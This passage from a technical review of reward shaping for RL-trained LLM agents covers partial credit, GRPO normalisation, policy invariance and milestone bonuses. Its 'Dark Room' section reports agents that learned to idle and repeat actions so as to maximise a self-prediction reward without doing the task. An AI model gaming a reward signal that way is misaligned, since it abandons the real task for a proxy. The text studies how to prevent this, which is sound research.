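Hu and colleagues chose partial credit for their 1,170 synthetic tasks, which range from data engineering to quantum computing. A program first generates the complete correct solution to a task, then damages or removes parts of it to make the agent's starting files. Since the program knows every correct intermediate result, it can grade the workspace after each turn. The grade Φ is 0 for the untouched files and 1 exactly when the final checker would accept the workspace. The reward for a rollout τ is

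$$R(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ passes}] + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big) = \mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ passes}] + \lambda\,\Phi(s_T),$$

with λ = 0.25. The first term is 1 if the agent submits and the checker accepts the result, and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues state openly that this changes the objective. They keep the terminal potential because setting it to zero would make the rewards in every all-failing group identical again.

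If an agent passes with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. At p = 0.05, doubling the group size from eight to sixteen only lowers the share of groups that fail entirely from 66% to 44%. Hu and colleagues trained with groups of 24, and the untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved 3.2% of the tasks in a single attempt. If it had the same 3.2% chance on every task, about 46% of those groups would fail entirely. The true share is higher because some tasks are much harder than others.

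**Groups with no passing rollout.** To see whether Φ distinguishes between real failures, Hu and colleagues generated 12 versions of their warehouse task and ran eight rollouts on each with the untrained model and eight with a trained one, for a total of 24 groups and 192 rollouts. No rollout earned the outcome reward, so all 24 groups would have been useless for training with outcome rewards alone. But the final values of Φ varied within every group. Rollouts tended to end at particular levels, such as 0.05 with only part of the schema in place, 0.26 with every table partly loaded, and 0.69 with the schema and the main records complete. All 24 groups come from one type of task, so they don't show how often Φ would separate failures on other types.

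Partial credit also changes the weights in groups that contain a success. Suppose one rollout passes and three fail with Φ at 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With outcome rewards alone, each failure gets a weight of about −0.58. With λ = 0.25, the weights are about −0.37, −0.61 and −0.74. Training still discourages the failure with Φ at 0.75, but only half as strongly as the one with Φ at 0.

**Comparing reward rules.** Hu and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model under several rules and tested it on 18 professional computing and mathematics tasks, with five attempts at each:

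| Training reward | Mean score | Mean best-of-five score | Share of attempts that pass | Share of tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 16.7 |
| Outcome plus current Φ each turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 9.7 |
| Outcome plus change in Φ, pooled comparison | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 10.9 |
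| Outcome plus change in Φ, turn-by-turn comparison | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 9.0 |

The last two rows use the same reward but compare rollouts differently. The pooled version measures every turn against an average for whole rollouts, and the other measures each turn against the same turn in the group's other rollouts.

The turn-by-turn version did best, but the rise from 0.06 to 0.11 in the share of tasks solved is only one additional task out of 18. The outcome-only and pooled runs give the fairest test of keeping the potential because they differ least in other respects. With the potential, scores are 0.03 higher and pass rates are the same. A reward for partial progress would be expected to have this effect, but the recipe used one random seed, and a difference this small could be chance. The saving in computation is clearer. The outcome-only run needed about one and a half times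 as many GPU-hours per step as the pooled run, probably because training discards groups whose rewards are all equal and generates new ones.

No run set the potential's last value to zero. If training compares only total rewards, such a run would be equivalent to the outcome-only run.

After training, the 27-billion-parameter model solved five of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, up from three before and equal to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On selected tasks from two harder benchmarks, its pass rate rose from 0.09 to 0.14 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and from 0.04 to 0.10 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Training a larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, raised its pass rates on the same tasks from 0.20 to 0.27 and from 0.29 to 0.37, respectively. These before-and-after comparisons do not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the new tasks.

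Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only synthetic terminal tasks and that their models still trail the best ones on the hardest benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 passes a little over half of the attempts on both sets of Terminal-Bench tasks. New kinds of work also require someone to write and validate more of the environment. Hu and colleagues used λ = 0.25 throughout and did not tune it.

### Which rankings survive

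Under Hu and colleagues' reward, a passing rollout earns 1 + λ = 1.25 and a failing one earns at most λ = 0.25, so a failing rollout always earns less than a passing one, however much partial progress it makes. This still holds when Φ doesn't always reach 1 on a pass, as long as Φ stays between 0 and 1 and λ is below 1, because a pass then earns at least 1 and a failure at most λ. So if some policy passes every time, the policies that maximize the shaped reward also pass every time.

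But real policies pass only some of the time, and the ranking of two such policies can reverse. Suppose that policy A works carefully and passes 30% of the time, and that its failures end at Φ = 0.9 on average. Policy B takes a shortcut that passes 40% of the time but otherwise leaves little usable work, with an average Φ of 0.1. Their expected rewards are

$$
\begin{aligned}
A &: \quad 0.3 \times 1.25 + 0.7 \times 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.5325 \\
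B &: \quad 0.4 \times 1.25 + 0.6 \times 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.515.
\end{aligned}
$$

A gets a higher shaped reward than B, although B completes the task more often. If the terminal potential were zero and both started in the same state, B's shaped reward would be higher by exactly 0.1.

Hu and colleagues give a limit on how large such a reversal can be. Let the policies pass with probabilities p₁ < p₂, and let Φ̄₁ and Φ̄₂ be the average final potentials of their failures. The first policy's expected reward minus the second's is

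$$(p_1 - p_2)(1+\lambda) + \lambda\big[(1-p_1)\bar\Phi_1 - (1-p_2)\bar\Phi_2\big].$$

The worst case is Φ̄₁ = 1 and Φ̄₂ = 0, where the first policy's failures are all complete but unsubmitted and the second's contain nothing of value. Even then, the first policy can come out ahead only if

$$p_2 - p_1 < \frac{\lambda(1-p_1)}{1+\lambda} \le \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

At λ = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.2, so a policy that passes at least 20 percentage points more often always ranks higher. For p₁ = 0.3, the tighter bound is 14 points. With the averages in the example, B would overtake A at a pass rate of about 41.4%.

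A smaller λ makes reversals rarer. In the example, A is ahead only when λ is above about 0.21. At λ = 0.05, no reversal can exceed 4.8 percentage points. The signal from groups in which every attempt fails need not shrink in proportion. If training divides the rewards by their spread, λ cancels in those groups. Hu and colleagues warn that Φ is then the entire objective for such a group, so a poor measure of progress could do serious harm.

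They also argue that any distortion from partial credit would show up in their results, which include the agent's pass rate. In the nine-billion-parameter comparison, pass rates did not fall below those of the outcome-only run. That is some evidence against a large distortion, but 18 tasks are too few to rule out a small one.

### Choosing between them

A reversal isn't always bad. If a person will finish whatever the agent leaves behind, policy A may be more useful, and partial credit describes the goal better than pass or fail. Policy A may also be easier to improve, since its failures lack only the last part of the work. But a nearly complete migration can be worthless to a shop that can't open until the totals agree. A designer who cares only about complete successes has good reason to set the terminal potential to zero.

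The choice also depends on the agent's current pass rate. At 40%, a group of eight attempts fails entirely less than 2% of the time, so partial credit adds a training signal to very few groups, and the designer may not want to risk reversals for it. At 1%, most groups fail entirely, and without partial credit most of the computation is wasted. Reversals can also be larger at low pass rates, but an objective that ranks policies perfectly is of little use if it rarely provides a training signal.

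A designer could start with partial credit and lower λ to zero as the agent improves. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues used a schedule like this for advice that was not a potential difference. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues object that such a schedule preserves the optimal policies only by removing the shaping for part of the training. This may be acceptable for partial credit, which the agent needs most at the beginning. Hu and colleagues didn't try such a schedule.

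Cipollone and colleagues avoid the choice by training two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped reward, with the terminal potential kept, and chooses the actions to try. The other receives only the original reward and provides the final policy. They prove that the second learner converges to an optimal policy for the original task if its algorithm can learn from actions another policy chose. Group-relative training doesn't fit this scheme easily because it mostly reinforces or discourages a model's own recent rollouts.

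*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcome reward in place of the potential after the last action. It defines the potential of an observation as the average return of the group's rollouts that reached it, and scores each action by the change in potential. At γ = 1, the scores in a rollout sum to its outcome reward minus the starting potential, so two failures from the same start still have equal totals.

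Zheng and colleagues compare each action with other actions that agents took after the same observation, instead of using the totals. In two rollouts of one household task, the agent reached a closed cabinet where it was supposed to put a mug. In one rollout it opened the cabinet, and in the other it issued a command to go to the cabinet, where it already was. Opening the cabinet received more credit, even though both rollouts later failed.

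Zheng and colleagues do not claim policy invariance for this method. The method also depends on some rollouts succeeding, because its potentials are averages of returns. If every rollout in a group fails and the task gives no reward before the end, all the potentials and the differences between them are zero. The method would therefore have provided no training signal from the 24 warehouse groups that Hu and colleagues could rank by inspecting the workspace.

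## How training algorithms use a telescoping reward

PGPO could distinguish two failed rollouts because it compared individual actions instead of rollout totals. The policy-invariance theorem concerns only totals, but a training algorithm also sets how strongly to encourage each action in a batch of rollouts. With γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, the same shaping reward can have no effect, change only the noise in the updates, or change the task the agent learns, depending on how the algorithm sets those strengths.

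GRPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's parameters θ along an estimate of

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

Here $h_t$ is the transcript before a step and $a_t$ is the action the agent then takes. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes this action more likely, and $w_t$ is the action's weight. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several weights that give the correct direction on average, including the total reward of the rollout and the reward that comes after the action.

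Suppose the migration agent recovers from dropping the table, verifies the totals at step 6 and passes, with an outcome reward of 1. Before any comparison with the rest of the group, its steps could get these weights:

| Step | Action | Φ before | One score for the rollout | Reward from this step on | This step's reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Migrates the schema | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
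| 3 | Drops a table | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Restores the table | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Loads the data | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Verifies the totals and submits | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### One score for the whole rollout

If every action is weighted by the rollout's total reward, the weight is R − Φ(s₀), where R is the outcome reward. The offset Φ(s₀) is the same for every rollout in the group, so subtracting the group's mean removes it, and every weight in the GRPO formula is the same as it was without shaping.

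In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict how much text a language model still has to write, and suggest using its output as a potential. They would freeze the network before training the language model and set the terminal potential to zero, so standard GRPO would cancel the shaping. The proposal can help only algorithms that give different tokens different credit, and they leave such training to future work.

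### The reward that follows each step

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so an algorithm can weight it by later rewards alone. The potential differences from step t onwards telescope as before, which gives

$$w_t = R + \sum_{u=t}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{u+1}) - \Phi(s_u)\big) = R - \Phi(s_t).$$

The potential now acts as a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return before using it as a weight. A baseline leaves the expected gradient alone as long as its value is fixed before the agent picks the action. For a given state and transcript, its average contribution is

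$$\Phi(s_t)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = \Phi(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. The argument doesn't need Φ to be a good measure of progress.

The quality of Φ does affect the noise. If the agent passes with probability p from some state, and the baseline there is b, the mean squared weight is

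$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2,$$

and larger weights generally mean noisier updates. Take a state with Φ = 0.75. If the agent passes from there 90% of the time, subtracting Φ lowers the mean square from 0.90 to 0.11. If the work is nearly complete but contains a mistake that the agent rarely finds, and it passes only 5% of the time, subtracting Φ raises the mean square from 0.05 to 0.54. Group-relative training already subtracts one average for the whole group, so a potential is useful here only if it predicts success better than that average does.

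When every rollout in a group fails, the weights are −Φ(s_t), so they are no longer all zero, but they don't reward progress. At Φ = 0.75, the next action gets a weight of −0.75 whether it improves the workspace or damages it. If no action from that state leads to a pass, the resulting updates cancel over many rollouts, and until then they only add noise.

### Only the step's own reward

An algorithm that uses the last column of weights trains the agent to be greedy, even though that column looks the most sensible because it is the only one that gives a negative weight to dropping the table. Each step before the last has weight Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t). The second term is again a baseline, which leaves the potential of the next state, so the agent learns to take whichever action raises Φ most right away.

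Suppose an agent has reached three milestones and notices that the new schema rounds every price to a whole number. If it drops the new tables and starts again from the backup, Φ falls from 0.75 to 0.25, but the agent passes 80% of the time. If it leaves the tables alone, it passes 10% of the time.

| Credit | Start again | Leave the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from this step on | 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 | 0.10 − 0.75 = −0.65 |
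| This step's reward only | −0.50 | 0 |

The first row keeps the true difference of 0.7. The second row reverses the ranking because the later rewards that would have made up for the lost 0.5 no longer count towards this action. Policy invariance holds for the sum of the rewards, which this algorithm doesn't use.

*TRACE* (2026) builds its turn credit from one-step changes in an estimated value. These changes telescope, but the reversal above can still occur because each action gets only its own term. *TRACE* also adds the ordinary outcome weight and extends the credit over several steps, although the extended version no longer telescopes exactly. In the price example, an outcome term with the same coefficient as the step's own reward would favour starting again by 0.7, which outweighs the immediate loss of 0.5. If the step's own reward counted one and a half times as much as the outcome,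 the agent would again learn to leave the tables alone.

Crediting each action with only its own step's reward is correct if the potential Φ(s) is the true value V(s), which here is the probability that the current policy passes the task from state s. The step's reward then averages to the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. PGPO's average returns estimate V(s), so scoring each action by the change in that estimate is reasonable, but a milestone count does not measure V(s).

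### Critics and starting values

Many policy-gradient algorithms learn an estimate of V with a second network, called a critic. Schulman and colleagues combine its estimates over several steps in what they call generalized advantage estimation. At γ = 1 the weight of an action is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \kappa^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where r_t is the task reward for the step. They write λ for κ, but λ is already the shaping coefficient here.

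Schulman and colleagues point out that δ is the task reward shaped with Φ = V. At κ = 1 the sum telescopes to the return minus V(s_t), which is unbiased however poor the critic is. At κ = 0 only the step's own δ is left, which is usually much less noisy but is biased unless the critic is exact. Values in between partly cancel the later terms. If an agent loses 0.5 of potential now and regains it five steps later, κ = 0.95 leaves a penalty of about 0.11.

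Shaping also leaves the true advantage of every action unchanged, so adding a potential helps little if the algorithm already has an accurate critic. GRPO has no critic, and a potential computed from state checks can partly replace one without requiring a second network.

Wiewiora found the corresponding result for Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated values and corrects one entry after each step. With shaping, the correction is proportional to

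$$
\begin{aligned}
&r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \\
&\quad = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line is the correction for an agent that receives no shaping but has Φ(s) added to its table. If the two agents start with this difference between their tables and have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, so the difference never changes.

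For example, let γ = 1, let the learning rate be 0.5, and let a step with no task reward raise Φ from 0.25 to 0.5. The shaped agent starts at 0, has an error of 0.25 and moves to 0.125. The other agent starts at 0.25, has an error of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and moves to 0.375. The gap between them is still 0.25. The agents also behave alike if their exploration rule depends on the differences between the values in a state, as nearly all common rules do. Wiewiora extends the result to related methods such as Sarsa.

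In both Q-learning and group-relative training, the potential Φ is a guess at the value of each state. In Q-learning it determines where the agent explores first, so even its overall level matters. Müller and Kudenko improved learning just by adding a constant to Φ. In group-relative training that credits each step with the reward that follows it, adding a constant shifts every weight equally, and subtracting the group's mean removes the shift.

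### Turn-level credit in ProCredit

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, tested turn-level credit on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests across simulated phone and computer apps. Unit tests decide whether the final state is correct. The potential is the share of passing tests, leaving out those that already passed at the start. Ma and colleagues keep the terminal potential and multiply progress by c = 0.5, so the return from a turn onwards is

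$$R + c\,\big(\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_t)\big),$$

or the outcome plus the progress still to come.

Each action's weight has two parts. The first is the rollout's total score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO. The second is the return from that turn minus the average over all turns in the group, with no division by a standard deviation.

In their example, the user wants the wake-up alarm moved and two other alarms switched off. One rollout reads the alarm list, moves the wake-up alarm, switches off one of the others and prematurely declares the task done. The returns for these four turns are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Reading the list gets the same return as moving the alarm because all the progress comes after it.

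The success rates below are percentages on the standard test set, averaged over three training runs for each of three Qwen3.5 models:

| Training credit | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Final progress added to the rollout's score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Final progress plus turn-level credit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| The same with turn-level credit discounted at γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

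Adding final progress to the total did not consistently help, which fits the small difference in Hu and colleagues' ablation. Turn-level credit did better at every size. By the baseline argument, subtracting cΦ(s_t) shouldn't change the average direction of the updates, apart from a small correction because each rollout contributes to the average it is compared with. The gain from turn-level credit probably comes from less noise or from the extra undivided weight on the total, but the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

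Another version divided each turn's progress reward among its tokens, giving later tokens less. The four-billion-parameter model then reached only 63.2%, though the largest model did as well as before. The amount subtracted in this version depends on what the turn goes on to achieve, so it isn't fixed before the agent writes the token and can bias the update.

Discounting did more harm than any of these choices. At γ = 0.95, each additional idle turn cuts 5% from the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards. In more than 90% of groups where every rollout passed, the shortest rollout had the highest average credit. The nine-billion-parameter model learned to use fewer turns, and its success rate on hard tasks fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

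Partial credit also didn't help with all of the groups in which every attempt failed. Progress differed measurably in 55% of these groups for the smallest model and 39% for the middle one.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's formula divides the centred rewards by their standard deviation σ, which gives small differences a large effect. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the squared weights in a group of G rollouts sum to

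$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i^2 = \frac{G\,\sigma^2}{(\sigma + \epsilon)^2}.$$

If all rewards are equal, the sum is zero. He et al. found this complete loss of signal in 28–45% of training batches on mathematics problems. When σ is well above ε, the sum is close to G. For example, with ε = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 0.001, it is 99.8% of G. A tiny shaping reward can therefore take a group from no influence on the model to full influence.

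In a group where every rollout fails, let $S_i$ be the sum of the potential differences in rollout i, so that its reward is $\lambda S_i$. Both the mean and the standard deviation are then proportional to λ, and

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{\lambda S_i - \lambda \bar{S}}{\lambda \sigma_S + \epsilon} \approx \frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{\sigma_S}$$

as long as λσ_S is much larger than ε. The coefficient has cancelled. Take four failed migrations, with the terminal potential kept:

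| Φ at the end | Reward at λ = 0.25 | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Weight with division, either λ | Weight without division, λ = 0.25 | Weight without division, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 | −0.094 | −0.0038 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | −0.45 | −0.031 | −0.0013 |
| 0.50 | 0.1250 | 0.0050 | +0.45 | +0.031 | +0.0013 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.0075 | +1.34 | +0.094 | +0.0038 |

The size of the differences in Φ cancels as well. If four attempts all fail, three ending at Φ = 0.50 and one at 0.51, their weights are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. Three failures and one success would get the same weights, even though the difference here could be one item on a list of a hundred.

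Making λ small therefore gives no protection against a poor Φ in groups where nothing else guides the agent, though λ still matters in groups that contain a success. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the parts of modern training pipelines whose effect on shaping guarantees needs checking.

### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a case in which this amplification ruined the agents. The study covers 74 training runs of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most runs used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks of up to 50 steps. Others used WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a synthetic puzzle environment.

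At every step, the model predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score Φ_t between 0 and 1. The shaping reward was λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}), normally with λ = 0.1. With that value, the shaping rewards over a rollout summed to between −0.1 and 0.1, while the reward for success was 10.

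The training software treated each step as a separate sample and took the mean and standard deviation over all steps of the four rollouts in a group, up to 200 values. It therefore used the individual differences, which kept varying even though their sum was tightly bounded. Pooling the steps also allows a single weight to be much larger, up to about 14 with 200 values, compared with less than 2 with four.

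For the four-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the average success rates over the last six checks of 32 games were:

| Run | Success |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, λ = 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, λ = 0.03 | 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, λ = 0.1 | 1.0% |
| λ = 0.1, all-failing groups left out | 39.6% |
| λ = 0.1, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
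| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% |

As the algebra predicts, a tenfold change in λ made no difference. The weights in all-failing groups reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2 for the three values. The sweep doesn't test the cancellation alone, though, because agents also lost 0.1 for invalid actions, and differences in that penalty don't depend on λ. Wang attributes the collapse to the prediction reward because the runs without it had the same penalty and did not collapse.

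The run with λ = 0.1 improved at first, reaching 34.4% at training step 25, and then fell to zero by step 85. By the end, its predictions were always right and every rollout lasted the full 50 steps. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one, and visited 1.25 locations per game instead of 4.6. It also made fewer invalid moves than the healthy agent. The collapse reinforced itself because agents failed more often as they became more predictable, which left more groups where the prediction reward was the main difference between rollouts. Removing the division after the collapse didn't help because there were no successes left to learn from.

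Training without the division from the start, with nothing else changed, prevented all this. But these agents did no better than agents trained under the same rule without the prediction reward, so the reward had no measurable benefit. In a larger test of 140 games, the agent with the reward but no division scored 52.9%, the one without the reward 57.9%, and the collapsed agent 0.7%. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run each, which makes the small differences less certain but hardly weakens the evidence for the fall to zero.

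Results from other algorithms suggest that the division within groups causes the collapse. A variant that compared smaller groups of steps but kept this division also collapsed. Three methods did not: one with a critic, one that subtracts a group average without dividing, and one that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

The experiments don't show that milestone checks are equally dangerous, because the potential they tested scored the policy's own predictions. An agent could raise that potential by staying where nothing changed, and the invariance theorem doesn't cover potentials that depend on the policy like this. Listing the same directory repeatedly wouldn't raise the score from a check on a database's state. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers of the same variance, success fell to 23.4% but never stayed stuck at zero. Amplified noise was therefore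 harmful, but the complete collapse seems to have required a signal that the agent could control without doing the task. Ma and colleagues also divided their rollout scores by the group's standard deviation, but they took their potential from the environment's own tests, and their agents improved.

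## First-achievement bonuses and current-state differences

Ma and colleagues reran the task's tests after every turn, so an agent that switched an alarm off and later switched it on again lost the reward it had gained. Many designers instead reward a milestone the first time the agent reaches it and never deduct that reward. The two rules give different totals when a milestone holds at some point in the rollout but not at the end. This can happen because the agent ruined its own work, because the task required it to undo something, or because the milestone was an event that couldn't last.

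### The flags as part of the state

Let $c_i(s)$ be 1 if the check for milestone i passes in workspace state s and 0 if it fails, and let $w_i$ be the milestone's weight. The current-state difference rewards the rise or fall in what holds now:

$$D_{t+1} = \sum_i w_i\,\big(c_i(s_{t+1}) - c_i(s_t)\big).$$

For a first-achievement bonus, the training code keeps a flag for each milestone. The flag turns on the first time the check passes and stays on for the rest of the rollout. The reward is the rise in the flags:

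$$f_{i,t} = \max_{0 \le u \le t} c_i(s_u), \qquad B_{t+1} = \sum_i w_i\,\big(f_{i,t+1} - f_{i,t}\big).$$

Both sums telescope at γ = 1. A flag is on whenever its check passes, so the bonuses never total less than the differences. The two totals differ by the combined weight of the milestones that held at some point but don't hold at the end.

Adding the flags to the state makes the first-achievement bonus Markov, which it isn't with respect to the workspace alone. The enlarged state is (s, f), each flag updates to the larger of $f_i$ and $c_i(s')$, and the potential is

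$$\Psi(s, f) = \sum_i w_i f_i.$$

The bonus for a step is then exactly Ψ(s′, f′) − Ψ(s, f), so a first-achievement bonus is a potential difference with the terminal potential kept. If the designer set Ψ to zero at the end of the episode, the last step would cancel every bonus. Because the terminal potential is kept, a one-time bonus can change which route an agent prefers, as Wang and colleagues warned. They store the flags in a dictionary that persists through an episode and resets before the next one.

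The agent may also need to see the flags. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player collects and trains creatures and travels between towns. The agent received a reward of 2 for each completed story event and 0.005 for each new map square. Its input included both sets of flags, as a list of completed events and an image of the squares it had visited.

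A plain bonus has no discount correction, so with γ below 1 it is worth more the sooner it arrives. When the agents could choose their first Pokémon, they consistently took Charmander, because any choice triggered an immediate reward and Squirtle and Bulbasaur were one and two button presses further away. Squirtle is the best choice against the first gym leader, but beating him takes over 3,000 steps. With γ at 0.997, a reward that far away is multiplied by about 0.0001. Correcting the bonus for the discount would remove the incentive to collect it sooner, but it wouldn't increase the discounted value of beating the gym leader.

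### Five traces of the migration

The table below gives each milestone a value of 1 and omits the outcome reward. Two of the traces need an extra milestone. In one, the agent fills a staging table, which temporarily holds the old records while the agent converts them, and the final checker rejects the workspace if the staging table is still there. In the other, the agent must tell the shop's staff that the system is going offline, and the check for this passes only on the step in which the agent sends the message.

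| Trace | Milestones that hold | Flags that are on | Total bonus | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Progress lost at the end | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Break and repair | 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Staging table filled, used and dropped | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Message sent between backup and schema | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |

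Neither rule penalizes an agent for breaking and repairing a table instead of going straight to the same state. A designer who wants to discourage this needs to add a separate penalty. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which trains visual agents on long tasks, combines current-state differences with a fixed deduction for each error, such as a failed tool check or an unsupported answer. An agent that loses a verified result and regains it therefore still loses reward for every error.

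On the staging trace, the difference rule deducts 1 for dropping the table, which the task requires. An agent that drops the table passes with a milestone reward of 4, while one that leaves it in place fails with 5, so an outcome reward of 1 makes their totals equal. Smaller milestone weights avoid the tie. If the five milestones share a total weight of 0.25, dropping the table lowers the milestone reward by 0.05, so it increases the expected total whenever it raises the chance of passing by more than five percentage points.

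It would be better to rewrite the check to pass if the staging table is full *or* the records are already in their final tables. The count then goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and never falls. This version also gives full credit to an agent that loads the records directly, whereas a bonus for filling the staging table rewards a step the agent may not need.

The message causes a different problem because its check stops passing on the same step that completes the schema migration. The difference for that step is +1 − 1 = 0, so the migration appears to achieve nothing. If the mail server keeps a folder of sent messages, a state check can use it to confirm that the message was sent. Otherwise, only a flag can record this.

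### Work that the agent later destroys

Once a milestone's flag is on, the agent keeps the bonus even if it later undoes the milestone. Suppose two rollouts both take the backup and migrate the schema, one of them then drops a table, and both fail. Both earn a bonus of 2, so group-relative training gives them the same advantage. With current-state differences, the rollout that kept its work scores 2 and the one that dropped the table scores 1.

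Some designs even reward the destructive step itself. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) divides each rollout into segments that end when the agent completes a milestone. Every action in a completed segment receives the milestone's reward times $\gamma^k$, where k is the number of steps remaining until the milestone, and actions after the last milestone receive nothing. On the break-and-repair trace, the agent drops the table two steps before it finishes loading the data. With γ = 0.95, dropping the table would receive about 0.90 of the milestone's reward. The detour may still score below average, because the method compares segments that reached the same milestone, and loading the data immediately would have received the full reward.

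Crediting each step with the return through the end of the rollout partly addresses this objection. If dropping a table lowers the chance of passing from 60% to 10%, the expected outcome reward after that step falls by 0.5, regardless of the flags. But this helps only in groups where some rollouts pass.

Differences have a cost of their own, which appears when each step is credited with all the reward from that step on. For the trace that loses progress at the end:

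| Step | Action | Bonuses from this step on | Differences from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the backup | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Migrates the schema | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Drops a table | 0 | −1 |

The columns differ by 1 in every row. The loss at step 3 lowers the credit for the backup and the migration as much as it lowers the credit for dropping the table, even though those two steps were sound. The average credit over many rollouts is still reasonable. If the new schema survives to the end in 90% of them, migrating it earns 0.9 on average. But an agent that has only just learned to reach a milestone may lose it again most of the time, and the difference rule then only weakly reinforces the actions that reached it.

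This is the best case for bonuses, and it applies most clearly where the agent is still exploring. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid robot climbs a ladder to replace a light bulb. Its climbing exercise rewards new maximum heights, a continuous version of a flag. Each metre of new height adds 500 to the reward, and a fall subtracts 200. On those two terms alone, a robot that climbs half a metre higher and then falls still gains 50, so the attempt was worth making. For the whole job, the benchmark instead uses potential differences based on the distances between the ladder, the bulbs, the fixture and the disposal crate. The robot's height would be a poor potential there because the robot has to climb down to finish.

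### Demolition that the task requires

Current-state differences can also discourage an agent from discarding work that it needs to replace. In the earlier example, where the schema rounded every price, starting over lowered Φ from 0.75 to 0.25 but raised the chance of passing from 10% to 80%. An agent trained on each step's own reward learned to keep the faulty tables. Software agents face the same choice when an edit temporarily breaks working tests.

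Crediting the step with everything up to the end of the rollout removes most of this deterrent, because the agent regains the lost potential as it rebuilds. If the designer keeps the terminal potential, however, a small part remains. Let λ = 0.25, let p be the chance of passing after a restart, and suppose that failed restarts end with only the backup in place while the faulty tables stay at Φ = 0.75. The expected outcome reward plus the kept potential is

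$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{start again}: &\quad 1.25\,p + 0.25 \times 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.0625 + 1.1875\,p \\
\text{leave the tables}: &\quad 1.25 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.75 \times 0.9 \approx 0.294.
\end{aligned}
$$

At p = 0.8, starting again is worth 1.01 and is clearly the better choice. But it is better only when p is above about 0.195, whereas in the original task the threshold is 0.1. With first-achievement bonuses, the threshold is also 0.1, because three flags stay on whether or not the agent starts again.

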